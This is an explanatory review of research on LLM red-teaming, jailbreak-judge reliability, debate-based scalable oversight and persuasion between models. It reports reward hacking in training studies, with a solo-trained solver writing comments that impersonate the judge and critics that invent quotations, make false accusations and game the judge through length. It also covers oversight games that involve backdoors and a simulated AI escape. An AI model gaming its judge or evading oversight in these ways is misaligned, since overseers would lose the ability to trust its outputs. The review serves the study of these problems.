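Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested 22 attackers on 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The attackers were open models, and the targets included both open models and closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

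The researchers tested each pair on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, using four automated attack methods with up to 25 attempts per request. HarmBench's own classifier, which took no part in the attacks, scored every reply. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the most successful method.

The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which the attackers scored between 0.15 and 0.62. An attacker's average success over all targets rose almost linearly with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. For each target, they took the highest success rate any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, and quickly beyond that point.

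### A line for each target

The researchers then fitted a straight line for each target, using the capability gap in log-odds, a kind of comparison that debate researchers also make:

gap = log-odds of attacker's exam score − log-odds of target's exam score

log-odds of success = *k* × gap + *b*

The median line has a slope *k* of 1.73 and an intercept *b* of −0.79. Its predictions look like this:

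| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.79 | 2% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.81 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.81 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.79 | 91% |

The curve for the Qwen2.5 targets also closely matched the success rates against closed reasoning models, which the researchers had left out of the fit. Those closed models all scored higher than every attacker.

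Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast how often human attackers will succeed, assuming they score 0.898 on the exam. The forecast is 31% of requests against a target with the same score and 11% against one that scores 0.95. It also assumes that people attack as well as a model with the same exam score, which the grid did not test.

### The Llama models that do not fit

Four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) were much harder to break than their exam scores predict. Before the attacks, Llama 2 7B scored 0.21 and Vicuna 7B scored 0.22, yet Vicuna is much easier to break. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the difference. Llama 2 refuses so readily that it turns away some harmless requests, and the early Llama 3 model appears to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models fit the general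 trend.

The researchers left the four models out of the median line. That is reasonable for a forecast about models trained like most others, but the four are also the clearest evidence that a target can become resistant without becoming more capable. Better safety training may also explain some of the trend among the other targets, if developers gave it to their newer and more capable models.

A target's resistance to jailbreaks also depends partly on chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models broke, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of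 the safety examples for 19%. These shares are rough because there were only 25 datasets (the interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%), but chance in training appears to matter about as much as the choice of data.

The pretraining run mattered even more for which attack worked best. Of 91 attack templates, the best one against a model stayed the best in 67% of comparisons when only the order of the safety examples changed, but in 27% when the pretraining run changed. In a study that tests every attack on just one copy of each target, this variation would appear as an interaction between attack and target. The interaction is real for that copy, but a retrained version of the same model may not have it.

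### Are the two slopes equal?

The slope of 1.73 measures only the attacker's effect, because the target's score is constant along each line. The target's effect appears in the intercepts. If the target's capability counts as much as the attacker's, as the gap account requires, the intercepts should not depend on the target's exam score. The Qwen2.5 curve also held for more capable closed models, which supports this, since a large difference between the two effects would have shifted those models off the curve. But attack success rates against those models were low, and many different slopes give similar predictions near zero.

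Targets with similar scores also differ in their intercepts. The Llama 3 family's curve lies to the right of Qwen2.5's, so an attacker needs a larger lead to reach the same success rate. The early Llama models' curves are even further from Qwen2.5's. With that much scatter among 29 targets, a moderate difference between the two effects would be hard to detect. The evidence that the effects have opposite directions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are equal in size.

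The broad trends can't settle the question either, because the attacker's trend averages results over targets, while the target's trend uses the best result any attacker achieved.

A general knowledge test seems a reasonable rough measure of the attackers' ability in this grid. Their average success correlated with their scores in nearly every subject, though more strongly in social sciences such as psychology than in science and maths. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may explain the difference, but strong models do well in every subject, so the difference is only weak evidence for this. They also note that training a model specifically to attack could make it much more effective without raising its test score.

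The exam is a poorer measure for targets, because it contains no harmful requests to refuse and ranks Llama 2 7B next to Vicuna 7B.

### The judge inside the attack

Jailbreak methods often include their own judge, which rates attempts during the attack and gives the attacker feedback. In the main grid, the attacking model also served as this judge. A model's success as an attacker might therefore have come partly from its skill at judging.

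To separate the two skills, Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, and changed only the inner judge. More capable inner judges agreed more closely with HarmBench's labels. Success rose with the judge's capability when the researchers counted only the attempt the inner judge ranked highest, but hardly changed when they counted all 25 attempts.

A better inner judge picked better attempts but did not lead the attacker to write better ones. Since the main grid counted every attempt, its differences between attackers probably reflect attacking skill. But the check used only one attack method, and neither attacker was strong. The best attackers might make more use of good feedback.

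### Same replies, different scores

All of these success rates depend on the scoring judge. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two classifiers score the same 12 million replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. IBM's Granite Guardian marked 4.4% of them as unsafe and HarmBench's classifier marked 0.3%, a difference due entirely to the judges.

Biroli then hand-labelled 500 replies from a related run of 4 million, setting aside 37 unclear cases. Only 14% of the replies that Granite had marked unsafe were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. But both classifiers had passed 3.8 million of the 4 million replies, and 3 of the 96 labelled from that group were harmful. Scaling up the hand labels gives a true rate of about 3.7%, much closer to Granite's success rate than to HarmBench's low one. Three harmful replies are thin evidence, and the plausible range runs from about 2% to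 9%. Still, a judge's overall rate can be roughly right even when most of the replies it marks unsafe are harmless.

False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite marked about 1.4% of replies unsafe, and almost all of those that HarmBench had passed were harmless. If the errors were independent, 25 attempts at that rate would give a 30% chance of at least one false success. After 10,000 attempts per request, Granite had marked at least one reply unsafe for all 400 requests, but 39 requests had no reply that both classifiers marked unsafe.

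Panfilov and colleagues also counted the best of 25 attempts, but they used HarmBench's stricter classifier. Biroli's hand labels imply that this classifier has a false-positive rate of about 0.06% per reply, or 1.5% over 25 attempts. False positives are therefore unlikely to have produced the trends in their grid, unless their attacks drew replies that were much harder to score than the ones Biroli labeled.

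### Six evaluators, one backbone

A scoring judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published evaluators against human labels. Five ran on the same Qwen model, so differences among them come from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own classifier.

On 400 replies from four targets, JADES agreed with people most often, at 92.3%, followed by StrongReject at 89.5% and HarmBench at 88.3%. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score, which falls when an evaluator misses successful jailbreaks or counts failed ones as successes.

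Another set contained 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages allow a reconstruction of the counts for two evaluators:

| Evaluator | False successes | Missed successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench made three times as many errors as JADES, but its success rate was only 2.5 points higher because many of its errors cancelled out. On a target that refuses nearly everything, there would be few successes to miss, so the false ones would dominate. (The developers of JADES built the set of 400, which might have favoured it, but JADES also did best on the other set, built by the developers of a competing evaluator.)

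Some judges err mostly by missing real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared a classifier and three general chat models on 596 human-labeled replies. It reports each judge's *precision*, the share of marked successes that are real, and *recall*, or true-positive rate, the share of real successes that are marked. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the judge's count to the true count. The classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it counted 17% too many successes. One chat model had a recall of only 0.06 and would have counted less than a tenth of the true number.

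### How false successes hide differences

Chang and colleagues measured *vulnerability*, the average share of a model's coherent replies that are not refusals. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four of the models to check their judge, the classifier WildGuard. Mean vulnerability was 0.477 using the judge's labels and 0.301 using the human labels.

The judge marked 212 refusals as compliance and missed 10 cases of compliance. That gives a false-positive rate *f* of about 0.264 and a true-positive rate *t* of 0.971. The human labels are uncertain too, since the two people often disagreed before discussing them, but almost all of the judge's errors overstated compliance.

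*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges the pass-rate equation into a form that suits this case. With *s* as the true success rate,

scored rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *s*.

The table applies the error rates of Chang and colleagues' judge to made-up success rates.

| Target | Attacker | True success | Scored success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | Weak | 2% | 27.8% |
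| Resistant | Strong | 6% | 30.6% |
| Vulnerable | Weak | 40% | 54.7% |
| Vulnerable | Strong | 70% | 75.9% |

The judge adds about 26 points to the measured success rate where the true rate is lowest and 6 points where it is highest, because resistant targets refuse more often and the judge mislabels some refusals as successes. It also shrinks every difference between attackers by 29%. Against the resistant target, the strong attacker truly succeeds three times as often as the weak one, but its score is only 10% higher.

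Measured in log-odds, the judge's scoring shrinks the strong attacker's advantage much more against the resistant target than against the vulnerable one. The true advantage is similar for both, at 1.14 against the resistant target and 1.25 against the vulnerable one, but after scoring it falls to 0.14 and 0.96. A researcher who fitted a separate line for each target would wrongly conclude that skill barely helps against the resistant one, and an analysis of variance would show an interaction between attacker and target that the judge had created.

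A lower false-positive rate still matters when true success is rare. At 5%, with no missed successes, a true rate of 2% becomes 6.9%.

### Correcting the scores

Chang and colleagues corrected the average for all 150 models by multiplying the judge's rates by its precision, estimated separately for two sources of prompts. Mean vulnerability fell from 0.528 to 0.278. This correction works for an average when the judge misses few successful attacks, but one precision figure can't recover the true differences between targets. In the made-up grid, precision is 7% in the lowest cell and 90% in the highest, although the judge's error rates are the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses *t* and *f*, would recover all four true rates.

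It would do so only if the error rates were constant, and they often aren't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four targets under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for direct requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

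Those figures exaggerate how poorly the classifier does on ordinary replies, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The variation between targets is more informative, and it matches Fiedler's finding that a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it scores.

The study also shows that scoring errors can change which attack looks best. Against a small Gemma model, an attack that used up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

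Another common remedy is to compare every target with a fixed reference model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does this because its judges flagged 37.9% of safe replies (*f*) and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, so they caught 83.6% (*t*). Subtracting the reference's score removes the constant *f*, but measured differences are still only *t* − *f* times the true ones. At these error rates, a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 4.6. The benchmark's developers also warn that errors may vary between systems and attacks, so they may not cancel evenly.

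### Rasch models of susceptibility

A success rate also depends on which prompts a target received. The *Rasch model*, the simplest form of item-response theory, estimates the target's susceptibility *θ* separately from each prompt's difficulty *d*:

log-odds of success = *θ* − *d*.

Suppose two targets each break on three of five prompts. If the first target's prompts have a difficulty of −1 and the second's have a difficulty of +1, their susceptibilities are about −0.6 and 1.4. On a prompt of difficulty 0, the model predicts attack success rates of 36% and 80%, even though both targets had a raw rate of 60%.

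Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used this approach with 79 models and 2,622 fixed attack prompts. They estimated the prompts' difficulties from 50 of the models, then predicted the other models' overall success rates from a few prompts each. With five prompts, the average error was 12.5 percentage points. It fell to 10.8 when they combined the Rasch estimate with the raw success rate and a prediction based on models that gave similar replies.

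Every target faced the same collection of prompts, so the study has no term for the attacker's skill. Adding one, as in the earlier log-odds model of generators and judges, could test the gap claim better. A researcher would estimate the attackers' skills and the targets' susceptibilities from the jailbreak results, then compare how steeply each changes with exam scores. Both estimates would share a unit that doesn't depend on the exam, and the early Llama models would simply have low susceptibilities.

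The Rasch model assumes that prompts have the same order of difficulty for every target. Chang and colleagues found that a new pretraining run often changed which attack template worked best, which suggests that this assumption is only roughly true. The model is therefore better suited to predicting how often a target will break than which prompts will break it.

The model also treats false successes as real susceptibility. Adding a floor equal to the judge's false-positive rate helps if that rate is the same for every prompt. Biroli tried such a floor in a different statistical model and estimated it at 0.3% for Granite, but the hand labels showed that the rate varied between prompts.

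Helm and colleagues checked their results with two judges. One counted any reply of at least ten characters as a success if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases, and the other was GPT-4o-mini. The success rates from the two judges correlated at 0.86 across the 79 models, so the choice of judge changed the ranking only moderately. It had a larger effect on the measured benefit of a defence. Borrowing a defence from the model with the most similar replies, instead of from another model by the same company, lowered the success rate by a further 4.1 percentage points with the phrase-based judge but only 0.9 with GPT-4o-mini.

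## Debate and persuasion: strong speakers or weak judges

Unlike a jailbreak attacker, a debater has an opponent, so a wrong verdict may also come from the opponent's weak arguments. Researchers usually rate debaters by how often they win, which also depends on the judge, though not in the same way as the acceptance of a single answer does.

### What an Elo rating measures

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to the same questions and then swap sides, so that neither could gain by drawing the easier answers. If *w* is the first debater's average win rate, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two Elo ratings, then

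*w* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means winning 64% of debates, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted all the win rates together, so even debaters that never met can be compared.

In this kind of debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so win rates average 50% under every judge and no judge can be lenient. But a judge's preferences still affect the ratings. Suppose debater A beats debater B in 76% of debates under judge X and 36% under judge Y. A then leads by 200 rating points under X and trails by 100 under Y. A's average lead is 50 points, and the choice of judge moves it 150 points up or down. A researcher who used only judge X would credit all 200 points to A's skill.

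Noise in a weak judge's decisions instead pushes the ratings closer together. If judge X decided half of its debates by tossing a coin, A's win rate would fall to 63% and its lead to about 92 points, although neither debater had changed. Khan and colleagues saw this effect when they had three models judge the same matches. The stronger judges spread the debaters' ratings over a wider range.

Separating skill from taste takes several judges, preferably from different companies, scoring the same debates. Measuring the judges takes gold labels as well, because a win rate doesn't show whether the right answer won. Khan and colleagues used such labels to give each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. When two copies of the same model debate, the Elo formula gives

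judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(wrong) − *E*(correct))/400)).

Adding 100 points to both ratings leaves the accuracy unchanged. More persuasive debaters help the judge only if they improve more at arguing for the truth than at arguing against it.

### Do better debaters help the judge?

Khan and colleagues found that they did. Their questions were about science-fiction stories, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. A tool marked genuine quotations, so the judge had some evidence to rely on. They made 20 debaters from four language models. They strengthened many of these debaters by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive, or by having a model criticise and revise the arguments. Each debater met four opponents, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

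Debaters with higher ratings had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer. When copies of the same model debated new questions, higher-rated debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. With only one speaker, a set-up called *consultancy*, the judge instead became less accurate as the speaker became more persuasive.

GPT-4-Turbo also selected the most persuasive arguments during preparation, so the ratings partly reflect its preferences. Ratings and accuracy differed with other judges. But stronger debaters still improved accuracy when one model selected the arguments and another judged them, so GPT-4-Turbo's preferences can't explain the whole result.

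Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one speaker and 60% with no help. When they were wrong after a debate, the most common reason was that the side defending the correct answer argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. The speakers therefore limited accuracy more than the human judges did.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. They rated five debaters from 512 pairings, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the main judge. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the judge could not see the source text. When debaters and judge had the same information, neither the ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much between debaters. That makes sense, because a judge that can examine the problem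 itself depends less on what the debaters choose to reveal.

Picking the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. This is consistent with the accuracy formula, since the selection may have helped both sides equally.

In the 2024 study, Gemini Pro 1.5 and an older Gemini judge both rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its general ability. The researchers suspected that Gemini judges are biased toward Gemini debaters.

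In both studies, the researchers prompted the debaters but did not train them to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win on the same kind of story questions. But they had to assign the debaters their answers, so the training could not show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

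### One rating for overseeing, another for being overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and measured how much each side gains from general capability. Each model played both roles, and the researchers fitted two Elo ratings per model to the win rates, one for each role. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the overseen side.

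They then related each game rating to a model's general rating *g*, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. The curve has three parts:

- Below a threshold *g*₁, the model can't play the game properly, and its game rating stays at a low plateau.
- Between *g*₁ and a second threshold *g*₂, its game rating rises by *m* points for each point of general rating.
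- Above *g*₂, the model has mastered the game, and its rating stays at a high plateau.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings roughly followed the three parts. For the oversight games, the researchers used a simpler line where the data showed no plateau.

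Away from the plateaus, if both sides gain *x* points of general rating, the overseer's lead changes by

(*m*(overseer) − *m*(overseen)) × *x*.

The gap account holds only if the slopes are equal, and the judge account holds only if the overseen side's slope is zero. With made-up slopes of 0.3 for the judge and 0 for the debaters, a gain of 400 general points on both sides would give the judge 120 more game points, enough to raise its win rate from 50% to 67%.

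On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general capability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other question sets showed a similar pattern, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat. So in debate, general capability raises the judge's rating more than the debaters', as the judge account predicts.

Capable models could be persuasive and still produce the flat line, because both debaters belong to the overseen side. A more capable pair argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one, and the two improvements can cancel out. Engels and colleagues expected the result for this reason.

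They also calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 general Elo points, the chance that every step succeeds was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (finding a hidden enemy among the players), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI.

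The 51.7% is less reassuring than it looks in the comparison, because it may be close to chance. Engels and colleagues based their debate game on the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge chose between two answers. If their game kept that format, a judge that guessed would win half the time. The chain probably doesn't help in debate either. When the debaters' slope is zero, a weaker pair is as hard to judge as a stronger one, so extra steps only add chances to fail.

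Oversight can also be poor when the slope is favourable. In the simulated escape, the overseer again improved with capability and the overseen model did not, yet oversight usually failed because the overseer started too far behind. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from capability than overseers did, but mainly because stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those written by weaker models.

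### When a critic's advantage reaches the judge

Stronger speakers can help a judge only if the judge makes good use of what they say. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. One copy of the debater, the proposer, gave a solution, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

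The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where it lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so it had little to add. Once a critic had spoken, the judges in those two pairs also checked the solutions much less often and instead summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony.

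Whether a critic helped depended on the difference between the critic's and the judge's ability to classify solutions. The difference in how many problems they could solve did not predict which pairs would benefit. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and its critic helped. Qwen3.5-35B had a larger lead, 13.2 points, but its critic did not help.

But each judge worked with only one debater, so these five pairs can't show whether the critic or the judge limited the others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds maths problems, offers the explanation that a judge must be above a minimum level of capability. Pairing the 122B debater with the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, would test this directly. If that judge still ignored good criticism, a better critic would not be enough.

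### Training a solver and its critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested what happens when training rewards both speakers for winning. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of roughly Gemini 2.5 Flash's class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

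In the solo condition, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate condition, the same policy also played a critic, which replied to the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a share *r* of the votes accepted it, the solver's reward was *r* and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The researchers used gold labels only to measure the results, except in a third condition that rewarded correct answers directly.

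| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 0.726 |
| Judge, after hearing a trained critic | 0.747 |
| Gold label | 0.773 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. This modest gain is based on three solo runs, four debate runs with slightly different settings, and one run with the gold label. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is too confident, because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

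The larger difference came after the peak. The researchers tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. In the solo condition, the correlation fell steadily, and the rewards the judge gave kept rising while the policy's accuracy declined. With a critic, both the correlation and the accuracy stayed stable for much longer. A developer without gold labels could not tell when to stop solo training, so staying near the peak accuracy matters more than raising it by two points.

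The solo policy learned blatant exploits, writing comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its answers. The frozen judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Part of debate's stability may come from slower learning. To keep two-player training stable, debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. That could delay exploits even if the critic did nothing useful. But slower learning is a poor explanation for the higher peak, and accuracy stayed high long after it levelled off about 40% of the way through training. A solo run at the lower learning rate would have made the comparison cleaner.

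Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This sped up hacking when the solver trained without a critic. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With this extra round, training with the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and one critique. The extra round did not help with the standard judge in preliminary tests, so its value depended on the judge.

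### When the critic games the judge

The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, its speeches grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words kept the game balanced, but they left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will normally learn to game the judge unless developers restrict them.

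This kind of gaming raises the number of correct answers that the judge rejects. It can also lower the false-positive rate, because a judge that rejects everything accepts no wrong answers. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth falls in either case, so it is the better measure for debate.

Under the weakened judge, the critic bluffed even with a word limit. It invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and put its claims in capital letters. After training, critics prompted to confirm correct solutions behaved like those told to attack.

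The critic may have lacked the skill to find real mistakes, or the judge may have failed to reward that skill. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic in two ways. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in persuading this judge of the truth, perhaps because its verdicts were noisy or rarely changed.

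Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker, frozen judge, and saw the gaming get worse. Although the solver's accuracy rose, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. With a stronger judge, the change was slower and less extreme.

Accuracy and gaming can rise together. A judge that rejects most correct solutions still gives them an above-average reward if it rejects wrong ones slightly more often.

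Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to how capable each policy was before training. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which could already solve and judge most of its easier problems. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own policy had room to improve at both solving and criticising. They also used more capable models and updated all of the policy's weights.

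The length of the critiques seems at least as likely an explanation. In both studies, the critic benefited from every rejection, and in Kenton and colleagues' main condition it also had the last word. Those features can't explain why only one critic dominated. But one team limited its critics to 150 words, and its critics dominated when they had no limit. Running the same models on the same problems with and without a word limit would test this. Wells and colleagues also reported only one random seed, so chance may account for some of the difference.

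Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a frozen critic did no better than solo training. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many samples and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

### Who persuades and who gives in

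When a speaker has no opponent, the listener may be lenient towards everyone, so results from a single pair cannot separate the speaker's skill from the listener's leniency. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a persuader's skill as its success rate with a listener, and the listener's resistance as one minus that rate. A 60% success rate therefore gives a skill of 0.6 and a resistance of 0.4, whether the persuader is strong or the listener is weak.

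In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) paired eight models, with each serving as both persuader and listener. The listener first chose between two actions in a morally ambiguous situation. The persuader then argued for the other action over four turns, and the listener chose again. The researchers measured how much the probability of the original choice changed.

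Models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The two most persuadable, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more resistant. In a grid like this, the listener would account for more of the variance than the speaker, as the judge did in Wang's training runs.

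The measure may exaggerate the difference, because it counts movement in either direction. A listener that answers at random would seem easy to persuade even if the persuader said nothing useful. Llama 3.1 8B may be such a listener. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked five models for their opinions on a different set of claims, and Llama's answers varied at least four times as much as any other model's. Repeating the question without a persuader would show how much movement to subtract.

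Susceptibility also depended on the scenario. When Huang and colleagues tried one strong persuader on Claude 3 Haiku, the probability moved by an average of 0.06 in scenarios with a clear right answer and 0.49 in ambiguous ones.

Bozdag and colleagues tested the same question more broadly. Their persuaders argued for debatable opinions, such as allowing the sale of lab-grown meat, and for false answers to factual questions. The listener rated its agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the persuasion attempt, and the score was the change in agreement divided by the largest change possible. Moving from 2 to 4, for example, covers two of three possible steps and scores 0.67.

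The ranking of persuaders stayed fairly stable, with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o at the top in longer conversations, but the ranking of listeners changed. GPT-4o was relatively hard to persuade of an opinion in one turn, but in longer conversations it was persuaded more than GPT-4o-mini. On false claims, both GPT models were over 50% more resistant than the next most resistant listener. These results agree only partly with the 2024 study. They support large differences between listeners, but a listener's score also depends on the topic and the length of the conversation. A grid with one topic would count these effects as part of the listener's main effect.

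Some pairs also reversed roles. When a weak persuader argued for a false claim, a stronger listener sometimes talked the persuader out of the claim and then reported agreement. That agreement fell when the researchers reminded the listener of the original claim. Bozdag and colleagues think these reversals inflated Claude 3 Haiku's apparent success at persuading listeners of false claims.

A model's persuasiveness seems to be a poor predictor of how easily it gives in. Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim (2026), in *AREG*, had models try to talk each other out of money. Persuasion and resistance had a correlation of only 0.33, and defenders generally had the advantage. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found the opposite relationship, with the best persuaders, including Mistral-Nemo, also among the easiest to persuade. The studies used different models and tasks, so neither result should be treated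 as a general rule.

There is also no settled predictor of susceptibility to persuasion. Huang and colleagues could not find one, although the largest models they tested were the most resistant. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

### A new listener or a new task

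Changing the listener often affects the ranking of persuaders less than changing the task does. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, using GPT-4.1-mini wherever a test needed a listener. When they replaced it with a Claude model in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Repeating those tests with the original listener gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the listener added little variation beyond ordinary noise.

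The eight reliable tests agreed much less with one another. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for noise in the tests. Among the five strongest models, the uncorrected average was zero. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another.

Refusals explain part of this. A model that declines to deceive someone scores zero, just like one that tries and fails. In one test, models had to argue for a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. A low score can therefore reflect unwillingness, and treating it as weak persuasion would underestimate what the model could do if training removed its refusals.

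Two language models may also share a weakness as listeners. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared six persuaders on three simulated people. Two were language models playing a person, and the third updated its beliefs using an explicit probability model. A persuader that used only trivial arguments ranked first with one language model and second with the other, ahead of all or most of the leading AI systems, but last with the third listener.

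## Where to spend mitigation effort

The best way to divide mitigation effort depends on how far exploits would fall for each extra day of work or hour of computing. A variance share describes only how much outcomes differed among the models in the grid. Even if the judge accounts for 90% of the variation in exploits, working on the generator may reduce them more for the same effort.

### Shares and leverage

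Suppose three judges are equally weak. Each accepts 50% of the wrong answers from generator A, 60% from B and 70% from C. The judges account for none of the variance and the generators for all of it. Yet the best change of generator, from C to A, lowers the false-positive rate by less than a third, whereas a new judge that accepted 2% of C's mistakes would lower it by 97%. The grid cannot show this because it contains no such judge. (Zhou's judge that had to answer first was an improvement of about this size.)

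A team can also make the opposite mistake and work on the judge when changing the generator would help more. In the invented grid where judges accounted for 64% of the variance, judge X was the strictest against every generator. A team that already uses X with generator C gains nothing from the other two judges, but it can cut its false-positive rate from 30% to 15% by switching to generator A.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) contains a real example of a result that could lead people to spend mitigation effort on the wrong side. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on GSM8K and based the reward on how likely an evaluator was to say that the answer was correct. Accuracy varied more across five generators with one evaluator than across six evaluators with one generator. But when accuracy collapsed in longer runs, they fixed it on the judge's side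 by showing the evaluator the correct answers to a few of the problems. Their comparison measured accuracy, not exploits, so it doesn't show where exploits come from.

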